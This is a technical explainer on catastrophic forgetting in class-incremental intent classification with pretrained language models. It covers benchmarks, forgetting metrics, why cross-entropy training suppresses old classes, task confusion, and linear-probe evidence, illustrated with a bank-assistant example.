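# Catastrophic forgetting in class-incremental learning with pretrained language models

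## What is class-incremental learning, and how is forgetting measured?

In class-incremental learning, a classifier learns groups of new classes one after another and, after each group, has to choose among all the classes learned so far, without being told at test time which group an input comes from. Training a neural network on the new classes changes weights that the old classes depend on, and accuracy on the old classes collapses. McCloskey and Cohen described this effect in 1989, and it is now called catastrophic forgetting. Starting from a language model already trained on a large amount of text does not remove it. *Class-Incremental Learning based on Label Generation* (Shao, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites a large comparison from 2022 in which such models did extremely poorly in this setting.

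A bank's customer-service assistant might sort each customer message by type of request, known as an intent, to determine the right reply. At launch in January, the intents include lost cards and failed top-ups. The bank adds transfers in February and identity checks in March. Each month's labelled messages cover only the new intents, but a customer who writes about a lost card in March should still get the lost-card reply.

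### The model and its parts

The assistant starts from a pretrained language model, a neural network trained to predict missing or upcoming words across a very large body of text. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Static Models* that the network acquires grammar and general knowledge from this training. It has no information about the bank's list of intents.

Most of the network, the backbone, turns a message into a vector of numbers called its features. In BART-base, a language model common in this research, the vector has 768 entries, and messages with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. On top sits the head, a small output layer that turns features into scores. For a text $x$ with features $h(x)$, the score of class $c$ is

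$$s_c(x) = w_c^\top h(x) + b_c,$$

where $w_c$ is a row of 768 weights belonging to that class and $b_c$ is a single number. The highest score wins. For 150 intents the head needs about 115,000 weights, less than a thousandth of the 139.5 million in BART-base. When new intents arrive, the bank's engineers add one row for each. Some systems use a different head, one that scores every word in the vocabulary, so that the model writes out the name of the intent instead of picking a row.

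Fine-tuning means continuing to train the network on labelled examples for the task, adjusting the weights of the backbone and head together to reduce errors. The alternative is to freeze the backbone and train only the layers on top of it. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas et al., 2020) compares the two with all classes available at once. On 77 banking intents, the language model BERT reached 87.19% accuracy as a frozen feature extractor and 93.66% after fine-tuning. A gain of that size is a good reason to fine-tune, and the obvious plan for the assistant is to do so again every month. This is called plain fine-tuning, and it is the baseline that every method against forgetting is meant to beat.

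### The formal setting

Training data arrive as a sequence of tasks $1, \dots, T$. Task $t$, one month's batch in the example, brings a set of classes $C_t$ and a training set $D_t$ of texts with labels from $C_t$. No two tasks share a class, so $C_t \cap C_{t'} = \varnothing$ whenever $t \neq t'$. The earlier sets $D_1, \dots, D_{t-1}$ are unavailable during training on task $t$. After training on all tasks, the system has to map any text to a label in $C_1 \cup \dots \cup C_T$ from the text alone, without the task number.

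The ban on old data needs justification, because without it the bank could simply retrain on everything. Saving computation is a weak reason at this scale, though it begins to matter for very large models. In *Continual Learning Using a Kernel-Based Method Over Foundation Models* (Momeni, Mazumder and Liu, 2025), fine-tuning BART-base on all 150 classes of a standard benchmark took about four minutes on one graphics processor, while the incremental fine-tuning methods took 11 to 23 minutes. Privacy is a stronger reason. Customers' messages contain names and account details, and a bank may have to delete them after a fixed period. Shao and colleagues give privacy and memory overhead as the two obstacles to storing old examples, and Chen and colleagues add that data-governance rules increasingly restrict the practice.

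Researchers call a method replay-free if it keeps no real training examples from earlier tasks, but such a method may still keep information derived from them. *In-context Continual Learning Assisted by an External Continual Learner* (Momeni, Mazumder and colleagues, 2024) describes its system as replay-free, although the system keeps an average vector for every class and a short summary that a language model writes from 20 training texts. A summary of 20 customers' messages could therefore meet the definition without necessarily satisfying a bank's privacy officer.

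### Two easier relatives

In *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), van de Ven and Tolias distinguish class-incremental learning from two other settings by whether the system is told at test time which task it faces and, if not, whether it must infer the task.

In task-incremental learning, the system is told which task each input belongs to. For example, a bank's customers might first press a button marked "cards", "transfers" or "identity", one for each month's batch of intents, so the assistant only has to choose among the intents behind that button. In domain-incremental learning, the classes stay the same but the kind of input changes. The bank might, for instance, open a service for business customers, who write differently about the same intents. The assistant does not know which kind of customer is writing and does not need to.

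*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) illustrates class-incremental learning with handwritten digits, which arrive two at a time over five tasks. The network has to choose among all ten digits, whereas if it were told the task, it would only have to choose between two, such as zero and one.

The distinction matters when reading older results. If the task is known, a system can keep separate weights for each task and load the right set, which prevents forgetting completely. For that reason, Momeni and Liu (2025), in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*, regard forgetting as solved in the task-incremental setting. This doesn't work for the assistant, which would need to know which month's intents a message belongs to before it could choose the weights. Some methods in class-incremental comparisons were originally task-incremental. One is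 LAMOL, which rehearses old tasks on synthetic texts. Shao and colleagues had to adapt it by giving it the same prompt for every task.

Real deployments rarely fit any of these definitions exactly. Customers still lose cards in March, so new examples of January's intents would keep arriving, which the strict setting does not allow. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) has a separate category for streams with overlapping label sets and blurred task boundaries.

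### Four text benchmarks

Three of the four datasets in this comparison consist of requests to an automated assistant.

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC. Crowd workers wrote short queries for 150 intents in 10 domains such as travel, kitchen and credit cards. A typical query is "is rice ok after 3 days in the refrigerator", labeled *food expiration*. Each intent has 100 training, 20 validation and 30 test queries. All of a worker's queries are in the same split, so no test query is a near copy of a training query by the same person. The dataset also has 1,200 queries that fit none of the intents, which class-incremental experiments leave out.

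Banking77, also called Banking, is a dataset by Casanueva and colleagues of 13,083 customer-service queries with 77 intents from a single domain. For example, "Tell me why my topup wouldn't go through?" has the label *failed top-up*. The intents overlap, and individual words can be misleading. "Could you assist me in finding my lost card?" has the label *card lost*, but "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" has the label *link to existing card*.

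HWU, also called HWU64, comes from *Benchmarking Natural Language Understanding Services for building Conversational Agents* by Liu, Eshghi and colleagues (2019). They paid crowd workers to write what they would say to a home robot and collected 25,716 utterances for 64 intents in 21 domains. For example, "please order some sushi for dinner" is an *order* request in the *takeaway* domain. The classes are uneven, and one intent for a smart-home device has only 77 examples.

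DBpedia is the exception, a set of encyclopedia texts. The DBpedia project, which Auer and colleagues presented in 2007, extracts structured data from Wikipedia, and several classification datasets derive from it. The 70-class dataset uses the middle level of a hierarchy. According to Baselight's *DBPedia Classes*, a page on a data-sharing site, the three levels sort 342,782 articles into 9, 70 and 219 categories. For example, an article that begins "Lions is the sixth studio album by American rock band The Black Crowes" is labeled *Work*, *MusicalWork* and *Album* at the three levels, and the 70-class task uses *MusicalWork*. A better-known DBpedia benchmark has only 14 classes, which Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for DBpedia14* describes as non-overlapping. Scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable.

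The 2025 paper by Momeni, Mazumder and Liu evidently swaps two dataset citations, crediting DBpedia to Liu and colleagues and HWU to Auer and colleagues. The group's 2024 paper cites both correctly.

### Two protocols, two sets of scores

Researchers turn an ordinary dataset into a class-incremental benchmark by shuffling its classes and splitting them into tasks. The way they split the classes varies, and the table shows the two protocols used for most of the replay-free results on these datasets.

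| Dataset | Protocol | Tasks | Training texts | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC | Momeni and colleagues (2025) | 10 | 10,000 | 750 |
| CLINC | Shao and colleagues (2023) | 15 | 15,000 | 4,500 |
| Banking | Momeni and colleagues (2025) | 7 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Banking | Shao and colleagues (2023) | 7 | 7,191 | 2,800 |
| DBpedia | Momeni and colleagues (2025) | 7 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| HWU | Momeni and colleagues (2025) | 8 | 9,000 | 1,000 |

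On CLINC, Shao and colleagues use 1.5 times as many tasks as Momeni and colleagues, so the model has more chances to forget. They also use more training data. Together, these differences have a large effect. With BART-base as the backbone, VAG, the system Shao and colleagues propose, ends at 65.69% under their own protocol and 76.42% under Momeni and colleagues' protocol.

Both Banking setups have seven tasks, but they are not quite the same problem. Shao and colleagues put 10 classes in each task, for a total of 70. According to Hugging Face's dataset card, the official test set has 3,080 texts for 77 intents, or 40 per intent, and 70 intents with 40 texts each gives exactly their 2,800 test texts. Their setup therefore leaves out seven intents, which gives the model fewer wrong answers to choose from.

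The size of the test set limits how finely one can rank methods. At a true accuracy of 90%, sampling error alone gives a 95% margin of about two points either way with 750 texts, and just under one point with 4,500. Two methods that finish one point apart on the smaller CLINC test are therefore practically tied.

Random shuffling also makes the benchmarks unlike the bank's situation, because the bank would probably launch related intents together. A random split of 77 intents into seven tasks of 11 puts any two given intents, such as *failed top-up* and *reverted top-up*, in different tasks about 87% of the time. The model then has to tell apart two very similar kinds of message without ever having trained on both in the same round.

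### Measuring what is lost

The accuracy $a_{t,i}$ is measured on the test texts of task $i$ after training on task $t$, with every class learned so far as a possible answer. The following invented figures describe an assistant that has gone through three months of plain fine-tuning, with the same number of test messages for each month's intents.

| Accuracy (%) | January's intents | February's intents | March's intents | All intents so far |
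|---|---|---|---|---|
| After January | 96 | | | 96 |
| After February | 70 | 94 | | 82 |
| After March | 48 | 62 | 94 | 68 |

Last accuracy is the accuracy over all classes after the final task, here (48 + 62 + 94) / 3 = 68%. Both protocols in the previous table use it as their main score. Averaging over texts gives the same result as averaging over tasks when the tasks' test sets are equal in size, but the two can differ otherwise. Momeni and colleagues measure accuracy over all the classes together, while Chen and colleagues define average performance as the mean over tasks.

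Average incremental accuracy takes the whole history into account. It is the mean of the last column,

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t,$$

where $A_t$ is the accuracy over all classes seen up to task $t$. For the assistant that gives (96 + 82 + 68) / 3 = 82%. The figure is higher than last accuracy whenever performance declines steadily, because it includes the easy early months, and a paper that reports 82% may be describing the same system as one that reports 68%.

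Backward transfer isolates the change on old tasks. Chen and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,i} - a_{i,i}\right).$$

The score on January's intents fell from 96 to 48, a change of −48 points, and the score on February's fell from 94 to 62, a change of −32. Backward transfer is the mean of these changes, −40. It excludes the last task because no task came after it. Chen and colleagues also define a forgetting rate, which measures the fall from each task's best earlier score instead of its first. Here each task's first score is also its best, so the forgetting rate is 40.

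Backward transfer is easy to misread on its own. An assistant that never exceeded 10% accuracy on any month's intents can lose little accuracy, so it can score close to zero, which looks like perfect retention. Forward transfer, the usual companion measure, compares a model's accuracy on a task before any training on it with the accuracy of a model trained only on that task. It has little use here because the head has no row for February's intents before February, so it cannot predict them.

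### Why accuracy falls even when nothing is forgotten

Backward transfer can be negative even when the model has lost nothing. Suppose the bank sets the scoring rule for each intent when it adds that intent and never changes the rule. A January message about a lost card is classified correctly if *card lost* gets the highest score. In February the bank adds more intents, and if one of them scores higher on that message, the correct answer becomes a wrong one. A wrong answer can't become correct, because the January intent that outscored the right one is still in the list. With fixed scores, accuracy on old tasks can therefore stay level or fall, but never rise.

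A decomposition that Momeni and Liu take from earlier theoretical work by Kim and colleagues puts this in terms of probability. For class $j$ of task $t$,

$$P(y_j^{(t)} \mid x) = P(y_j^{(t)} \mid x, t)\, P(t \mid x).$$

The first factor is the probability of the class given the right task, and the second is the probability of the task itself. Suppose the assistant picks the right intent for a constant 96% of the messages whose month it identifies correctly. In January there is only one month to choose, so accuracy is 96%. If the assistant identifies the right month for 95% of messages when there are two months and 90% when there are three, accuracy falls to 91.2% and then to 86.4%. If these figures hold equally for every month's messages, backward transfer is −7.2 points. The assistant would still be right 96% of the time if it were given the month.

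The number of classes alone does not determine how hard a benchmark is, though. When Momeni and colleagues fine-tuned BART-base on all classes at once, it scored highest on CLINC, the benchmark with by far the most classes. It reached 95.33% on CLINC (150 classes), 94.83% on DBpedia (70), 91.36% on Banking (77) and 88.60% on HWU (64). How much the classes overlap evidently matters more.

Those four figures are examples of joint training, the usual reference for incremental methods. Joint training uses the old data and trains on every class together, so the model faces the full list of competing classes without any forgetting. Comparing an incremental method with joint training on the same classes separates the effect of a longer class list from the effect of learning in sequence. If joint training on all three months' intents would give the invented assistant 92%, then 4 of the 28 points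 it lost between January and March come from the longer list, and the other 24 come from learning in sequence.

Other methods can score higher than joint training, although researchers often call it the upper bound of class-incremental learning. Joint fine-tuning is only one training recipe, and the best method of Momeni and colleagues, which never updates the backbone, scores slightly above it on three of the four datasets. The joint training score also depends on the backbone. On CLINC, it ranges from 93.20% for a small three-layer model to 97.60% for Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion weights. A method's gap to joint training is informative only when both scores come from the same backbone and the same data split.

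## Why does fine-tuning on new classes spoil the old ones?

Training on February's intents damages January's because it changes weights that the January intents rely on and doesn't train the assistant to tell January messages from February ones. The second problem could cause errors even if the old weights never changed.

### The addition experiment

McCloskey and Cohen taught a small neural network to add, as French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. The network first learned 17 sums that include a one, such as 4 + 1, until it got all of them right, and then trained on 17 sums that include a two. Accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of this training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget part of the first, but gradually. Ratcliff found the same sudden collapse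 in networks of other types and sizes. Both papers attributed the collapse to the single set of shared weights, which also gives a network its ability to generalise.

One early result suggested that pretraining might solve the problem. McRae and Hetherington pretrained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain, and later learning no longer caused catastrophic interference. According to French, the intuitive explanation is that new examples then closely resemble old ones and do not disturb them. In class-incremental learning, however, new examples can disturb old ones because they are similar. For example, "I found my lost card" closely resembles a message about a lost card but needs a different label.

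### How training pushes old classes down

Training a classifier starts by turning its scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},$$

where the sum runs over all classes. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. It is close to zero when the model gives the correct class a probability close to 1. Training moves each score against the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that score rises. For cross-entropy the gradient is simple:

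$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_c} = p_c - t_c,$$

where the target $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The gradient of every wrong class is its own probability, which is positive, so training lowers its score. Ahn, Kwak and colleagues (2020), in *SS-IL*, argue that this is why image classifiers trained in stages favour their newest classes.

In February every training text has a February label, so the target for each January intent is 0 at every step. Texts about delayed transfers also lower the score of *transfer cancelled*, but that intent has its own texts that raise it again, while the January intent *card lost* has none.

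Suppose the head has two January rows, *card lost* and *failed top-up*, and two February rows, *transfer delayed* and *transfer cancelled*. A February training text, labelled *transfer delayed*, reads "I sent money from my card and it never arrived". The new rows are still untrained and the word "card" raises the score of *card lost*, so the four scores are 2, 0, 0 and 0. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$, the probability of *card lost* is 7.39 / 10.39 = 0.71, and each of the others has 0.10. The gradients with respect to the scores are therefore 0.71, 0.10, −0.90 and 0.10. The table shows the scores, with probabilities in brackets, when each step subtracts the full gradient from them.

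| | *card lost* | *failed top-up* | *transfer delayed* | *transfer cancelled* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 (0.71) | 0.00 (0.10) | 0.00 (0.10) | 0.00 (0.10) |
| After step 1 | 1.29 (0.46) | −0.10 (0.11) | 0.90 (0.31) | −0.10 (0.11) |
| After step 2 | 0.83 (0.26) | −0.21 (0.09) | 1.59 (0.56) | −0.21 (0.09) |

The prediction flips after two steps, and for this message the new answer is correct. The harm comes from how training gets there, because it can't adjust the scores of one text in isolation. It has to change the weights, and other texts use the same weights. For a head like this one, *DLER* (2026) gives the update for the correct class, and the same rule covers the others:

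$$w_c \leftarrow w_c - \eta\,(p_c - t_c)\,h(x),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The score of class $c$ for some other text $x'$ then changes by $-\eta\,(p_c - t_c)\,h(x)^\top h(x')$. The more similar the features of the two texts, the more of the change carries over.

The January message "Could you help me find my lost card?" also starts with scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0 and is classified correctly. Suppose its feature vector and that of the transfer message both have length 1, their dot product is 0.8, $\eta$ is 1, and the terms $b_c$ are left out. After the same two steps on the transfer message, the January message scores 1.06 for *card lost* and 1.27 for *transfer delayed*, so the assistant now gets it wrong. With a dot product of 0.5, the error takes five steps to appear.

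The carry-over does not always hurt. *DLER* assumes that features are never negative, so the dot product can't be negative either. But a language model's features can have either sign, so an update on one text could raise the old class's score on another. A drop in $b_c$, however, lowers class $c$'s score by the same amount on every text. *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026), which studies how to remove a class from a model on purpose, derives that $b_c$ falls at every step of plain gradient descent when class $c$ is absent from the data.

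The push does weaken as the old class's probability falls. In the table, the gradient on *card lost* drops from 0.71 to 0.46 and then to 0.26. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) notes that the gradient becomes negligible once that probability is close to zero, but by then the old class already scores below a new one on texts like these.

Training also changes the backbone. The gradient with respect to the features is $\sum_c (p_c - t_c)\,w_c$, so the first step in the example moves the transfer message's features toward the row for *transfer delayed* and away from the row for *card lost*. Every text passes through the same backbone weights, so the features of January's messages move too, while January's rows still fit the old features. This drift may not cause most of the damage. Han, Song and Park (2026) found in *A Deafening Silence* that forgetting in language models of up to 1.4 billion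 parameters concentrates in the output vectors of words that the new data rarely contain.

Computing the softmax over only the new classes removes the downward push on the old rows. *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 100 image classes split into ten tasks, with networks trained from scratch. Accuracy fell from 80.7% after the first task to 7.9% after the tenth with plain fine-tuning, and to 10.1% with the restricted softmax. A model that classified the last task perfectly and got everything else wrong would score 10%, so the change recovered very little. It still let the backbone change, and it did not train the network to tell old classes from new ones.

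### Two solved tasks with no boundary between them

*Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* (Lesort, Stoian and Filliat, 2019) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Each input has two features, so it is a point in the plane, and each class has a row of two weights. The first task contains classes A and B, with one point each, and the second contains C and D.

```
  y
  1 |             A         B
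  0 |- - - - - - - - - - - - - -   missing boundary
 -1 |
 -2 |   D              C
    +----------------------------
      -3   -2   -1    0    1    x
```

Training on the first task gives A the row (−1, 0) and B the row (1, 0), which puts the boundary between them on the vertical line $x = 0$. Training on the second task leaves those rows unchanged and gives C the row (1, 2) and D the row (−1, 3), with a sloping boundary between them. The scores are as follows.

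| Point | Row A | Row B | Row C | Row D | Best in own task | Best of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | A | D |
| B (1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | B | C |
| C (0, −2) | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 | C | A or B |
| D (−3, −2) | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 | D | A |

The model solves each task perfectly on its own. When it has to choose among all four classes, it gets every point wrong, although it has forgotten nothing. A head would classify all four points correctly if each row had length 1 and pointed from the origin toward its own class's point. Nothing in training favored such a head, because training only compared A with B and C with D.

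This gap is called inter-task class separation. Lesort and colleagues explain why protecting old weights can't close it. To classify a point from class A correctly, the model must give it a higher score with row A than with row C. Row C doesn't exist during the first task, and the point is no longer available during the second, so training can't check or correct the comparison. The comparison may still come out right if good features happen to keep the classes apart.

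Letting all four rows compete during the second task would only partly solve the problem. Training would push the scores of rows C and D above those of A and B on the new points, but without old points, it could not detect when C and D score too high on them.

The backbone has the same problem. In an example from Lesort and colleagues, a network learns to tell white cats from black cats and later white dogs from black dogs. It can do both tasks by colour alone, without learning what distinguishes a white cat from a white dog. Similarly, if the bank adds *link to existing card* in February along with several transfer intents, the words "lost card" may be enough to identify it, because none of the other new intents mention a lost card. The model could then assign January's lost-card messages to the new intent.

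In *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*, Khademi Nori and Kim (2024) prove that a classifier's loss is equivalent to a sum of losses over all pairs of classes. Training on one task at a time reduces only the losses for pairs within a task. CLINC's 150 classes form 11,175 pairs, and when the classes arrive in ten tasks of 15, only 1,050 of those pairs fall within a task. The classes in the other 91% of pairs never appear together in training. Khademi Nori and Kim call the resulting errors task confusion, and they object to calling them forgetting because the model never learned to tell those classes apart.

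The Infeasibility Theorem states that a model can minimise every within-task loss and still not be optimal over all classes, assuming that the total within-task loss and the total loss over all classes have different minima. In an experiment with ten image classes split into five tasks, final accuracy was 18.74% with plain fine-tuning and 82.07% with joint training. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, reached 18.77%. The penalty preserved accuracy when the network was told which task each image came from, so it reduced forgetting, but the network still confused classes from different tasks.

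### The right task and the right class

The earlier decomposition into within-task probability times task probability comes from *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2022). Changed weights can lower either factor, while a missing boundary between tasks lowers the task probability.

Suppose a customer reports a lost card. The assistant gives a probability of only 45% that the message matches one of January's intents, but if it does, the assistant is 98% sure that the intent is *card lost*. The probability of *card lost* is then 0.98 × 0.45 = 0.44. February's intents share the remaining 55%, and if one of them has nine tenths of that, its probability is 0.50 and the assistant chooses it instead. Complete certainty within January would raise the probability of *card lost* only to 0.45, whereas doubling the probability of January would raise it to 0.88.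 When each task has only one class, the extreme case Momeni and colleagues use to justify their method, the within-task probability is always 1, so every error comes from choosing the wrong task.

The loss also splits exactly, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Here the total is −log 0.44 = 0.82, of which 0.02 comes from the choice within January and 0.80 from the choice of month. The total loss is therefore low when within-task prediction and task prediction are both good. It is low only then, because neither part can be negative and so neither can exceed the total. Kim and colleagues prove both directions for any model, however it was trained.

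They also connect task prediction to out-of-distribution detection, judging whether an input belongs to the kind of data a model was trained on. Each task has a detector that outputs the probability that a text belongs to it. A good task predictor can serve as a good detector for every task. Conversely, dividing each detector's output by the sum of all the outputs gives a task predictor, and its loss approaches zero as the detectors' losses do.

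That second result depends on the number of tasks. Suppose every detector gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, so the correct task's detector outputs 0.9 and each of the others outputs 0.1. With three tasks, the correct one gets 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.82. With ten tasks, it gets only 0.9 / (0.9 + 9 × 0.1) = 0.50. Detectors that are good enough for a few tasks may therefore be too weak once more are added.

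Their image experiments show how much accuracy can depend on choosing the right task. HAT, a method that masks the weights important to earlier tasks, has almost no forgetting, but on 100 classes in ten tasks it scored 84.0% when told the task and 41.1% when not. Building a stronger out-of-distribution detection method into its training raised the scores to 92.0% and 63.3%. Some of the gain came from better classification within tasks, but the gap between the two scores also shrank from 43 points to 29. Momeni and Liu point out that separate subnetworks also make task prediction harder, because the same input gets different features depending on which task's weights process it.

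HAT's 41.1% is also evidence against Khademi Nori and Kim's hypothesis that models which only prevent forgetting can't exceed 100/T percent on T tasks, a limit of 10% here. The features evidently separate many classes that the network never saw together.

Better detection did not always go with better accuracy. When Kim and colleagues applied a simpler detection technique to LwF, a method that distils knowledge from the old model, its detection score fell from 88.3 to 87.1 while its accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.8%. They attribute the accuracy gain to the technique's rescaling of the scores, which partly corrected LwF's strong bias toward recent tasks.

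The theory assumes that no input belongs to two classes of the same task or to two tasks. Banking does not fit either assumption well, because a real message can match more than one of its intents. The theorems also concern cross-entropy, and lowering it does not always raise accuracy. They do not specify how to build a good task predictor. If a class reappears in a later batch, Kim and colleagues treat the new examples as extra data for the task that introduced it. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) extends the theory to inputs that belong to none of the learned tasks, such as the 1,200 CLINC queries that fit no intent.

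## Is the old knowledge erased, or can the output layer no longer read it?

When the assistant misclassifies a January message in March, the cause may be the backbone or the head. Training on later months may have changed the backbone so much that messages about lost cards no longer get distinctive features. Or the features may still be distinctive, but January's rows in the head no longer match them. Refitting the small head is quick, but if the backbone no longer extracts the necessary information, the bank has to retrain it on the old messages.

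Researchers use a linear probe to test whether the old knowledge is still there. They freeze the backbone at some point in the task sequence and replace its output layer with a new linear classifier, trained on the features of labelled texts that include texts from earlier tasks. If the probe classifies the earlier tasks' texts well, the features still contain the information needed to classify them.

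Researchers had found that a model could recover its performance on an old task by replaying only 100 examples, which would be surprising if the model had lost all ability to encode that task. In an early use of the probe on language models, *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?* (2023), Tao, Feng and Zhao fine-tuned BERT on five tasks in sequence, froze it and trained a new classifier for each task. All five classifiers performed well. But each one had to choose only among the classes of its own task, which is the easier, task-incremental problem.

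### Fifteen tasks and a fresh classifier

*Learn or Recall?* (Zheng, Qiu and Ma, 2023) applied the test to class-incremental learning and started the current debate. The study split CLINC's 150 intents into 15 tasks of ten and used generative models, which write out the name of the intent. Under plain fine-tuning, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 10% by the end of the sequence. A model that got only the last ten intents right would score 6.7%, so the fine-tuned models got very few of the earlier intents right.

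They also trained a linear probe on the frozen backbone at successive points in the task sequence, using the training texts of all 15 tasks. Its accuracy barely fell after the second task. For Pythia-410M, an open model with about 400 million weights, the probe scored 91.08% after the last task.

The methods designed to prevent forgetting had nearly the same probe accuracy, even though their final accuracies differed by tens of points. One variant of LAMOL, the synthetic-rehearsal method, reached 43.37% final accuracy, and a probe on its backbone scored 91.30%. L2KD, which adds distillation from a teacher model to LAMOL's rehearsal, reached 22.48%, with a probe score of 90.88%. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the forgetting must be in the classifier.

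### How the old rows lose their place

If the terms $b_c$ are left out, the score of class $c$ is a product of two lengths and an angle:

$$s_c(x) = \lVert w_c \rVert \, \lVert h(x) \rVert \cos\theta_c ,$$

where $\theta_c$ is the angle between the row $w_c$ and the features $h(x)$. After sequential fine-tuning the new classes get much higher scores than the old ones. The length of the features is the same for every class, so the advantage must come from longer rows or from better angles.

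In Pythia-410M, the output layer's rows for new classes were not longer than those for old classes, and in the large version of BERT they were shorter. The simpler explanation, that new classes have longer rows and rescaling them would fix the problem, therefore doesn't fit these models.

To examine the angles, Zheng and colleagues measured how far the rows of each task move after the model has learned them. Let $S^i_t[m,n]$ be the cosine of the angle between the row of class $n$, which belongs to task $i$, and the average features of class $m$, measured after training on task $t$. The moving distance of task $i$'s rows, $k$ tasks later, is the mean absolute change

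$$\mathrm{MD}^i_{i+k} = \frac{1}{M N_i}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N_i}\left| S^i_{i+k}[m,n] - S^i_i[m,n] \right| ,$$

with $M$ classes overall and $N_i$ in task $i$. Suppose, with invented figures, that the row for *card lost* has cosines of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 with the average features of three intents in January, and 0.12, 0.04 and 0.02 in March. The changes are 0.18, 0.06 and 0.03, so the moving distance is 0.09. It would be zero if the row and the features had kept their relative positions.

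The old rows moved much further in the sequentially trained head than in the probes, where they stayed close to their starting values. The head's old rows moved further still when the backbone was frozen, so the head can drift even when the features don't change.

The head's update rule suggests why. Training on each February text pushes January's rows away from that text's features. Zheng and colleagues found that the features of different texts lie within a narrow cone, so pushing a row away from a February message also pushes it away from most January messages. Han, Song and Park's finding about output vectors is consistent with this explanation.

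The moving distance is limited as evidence because it counts every change, including one that brings a row closer to its own class. Freezing parts of the model gives more direct evidence. With Pythia-410M on CLINC and a head that compares only angles, plain fine-tuning ended at 5.97%. Freezing the backbone while continuing to train the whole head gave 6.08%. Freezing each task's rows once the model had learned them, while the backbone kept changing, gave 64.28%. Zheng and colleagues built their method, SEQ\*, on this result.

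That score is still about 27 points below the probe's. Freezing the rows prevents them from changing but does not create the missing boundaries between tasks.

### Was there anything to forget?

A probe score may also stay stable because the pretrained features were already good enough for the task. Pythia-410M's probe scored 91.05% on CLINC before any fine-tuning and 91.08% after all 15 tasks, so the sequence added almost nothing to the features that the probe could detect. Because there was little detectable new learning to forget, this result mainly shows that sequential fine-tuning left the pretrained features usable.

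FewRel, a dataset of sentences in which the model has to name the relation between two entities, is a more informative case. The probe score rose from 52.18% before training to 77.39% after eight tasks of ten relations each, so the backbone learned something useful and retained much of it. The protective methods also improved the features here, since probes on LAMOL's backbones scored 81% to 82%.

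Zheng and colleagues studied the effect of pretraining using Pythia's public checkpoints, copies of the model saved during pretraining. They probed the checkpoints from steps 0 (when the weights are still random), 16, 128, 1,000, 10,000 and 143,000 (the final step), each before and after sequential fine-tuning. The probe score fell during the first 128 steps and rose between step 1,000 and the end, although the two smallest models' scores fell somewhat again late in pretraining. Fine-tuning on the task sequence improved the score at nearly every checkpoint.

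On CLINC, even the randomly initialised models reached high probe scores after the sequence. Pretraining helped considerably only on the harder relation task. Zheng and colleagues credit both pretraining and the Transformer architecture that all these models share. The probe itself may also explain part of the result. For Pythia-410M, a probe over 150 classes has 153,600 weights, trained on 15,000 texts. Short requests often contain a telling word, such as "rice" or "recipe", so a classifier of that size may need little from the backbone beyond a consistent way of encoding words.

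The argument that stable probe scores can mislead had already appeared in research on images. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, proposed to measure forgetting relative to what the model gained from a task. With $a_{t,i}$ as before for the score on task $i$ after training on task $t$, the relative forgetting of task $i$ by the end of task $t$ is

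$$F_{t,i} = \frac{a_{i,i} - a_{t,i}}{a_{i,i} - a_{i-1,i}} .$$

In the running example, the assistant's head scores 0 on January's intents before January, 96 after it and 48 in March, so it has lost half its gain. Suppose a probe on the same backbone scores 88, 92 and 89 at the same three times. It has lost only three points, but it had gained only four, so its relative forgetting is 75%.

Hess and colleagues tested this on a network that learned 19 tasks of five image classes each. Except on the first few tasks, the features lost nearly all they had gained from learning a task, as the output did. To find out why the early tasks seemed better preserved, they trained the network again on the same sequence with one task left out. By the end of the sequence, the probe did almost as well on that task as when the network had trained on it, so the knowledge that seemed to survive could also be learned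 from the other tasks.

Their networks were not pretrained, and pretraining can protect features. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, compared image networks with and without pretraining and found that the features of pretrained ones hardly deteriorated. A pretrained language model starts with most of what it needs to recognize simple intents, so it learns little from each task that it could later forget.

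### The same formula in three places

In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the task-prediction theorem, treated the disagreement as a question of measurement. They computed backward transfer with the usual formula, but from three different scores.

The score of the trained head, which learned along with the backbone, measures how the deployed model performs. The score of a linear probe measures what a new classifier could recover from the features. For the third measurement, Kim and colleagues tested how well the features separate the classes without a classifier. They clustered the test texts without using labels, into as many groups as there are classes, then matched groups to classes to maximize agreement. The score is the share of texts in the right group. This measure can reveal damage that a probe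 hides, because a probe trained on labels can compensate for features that have shifted or become less distinct.

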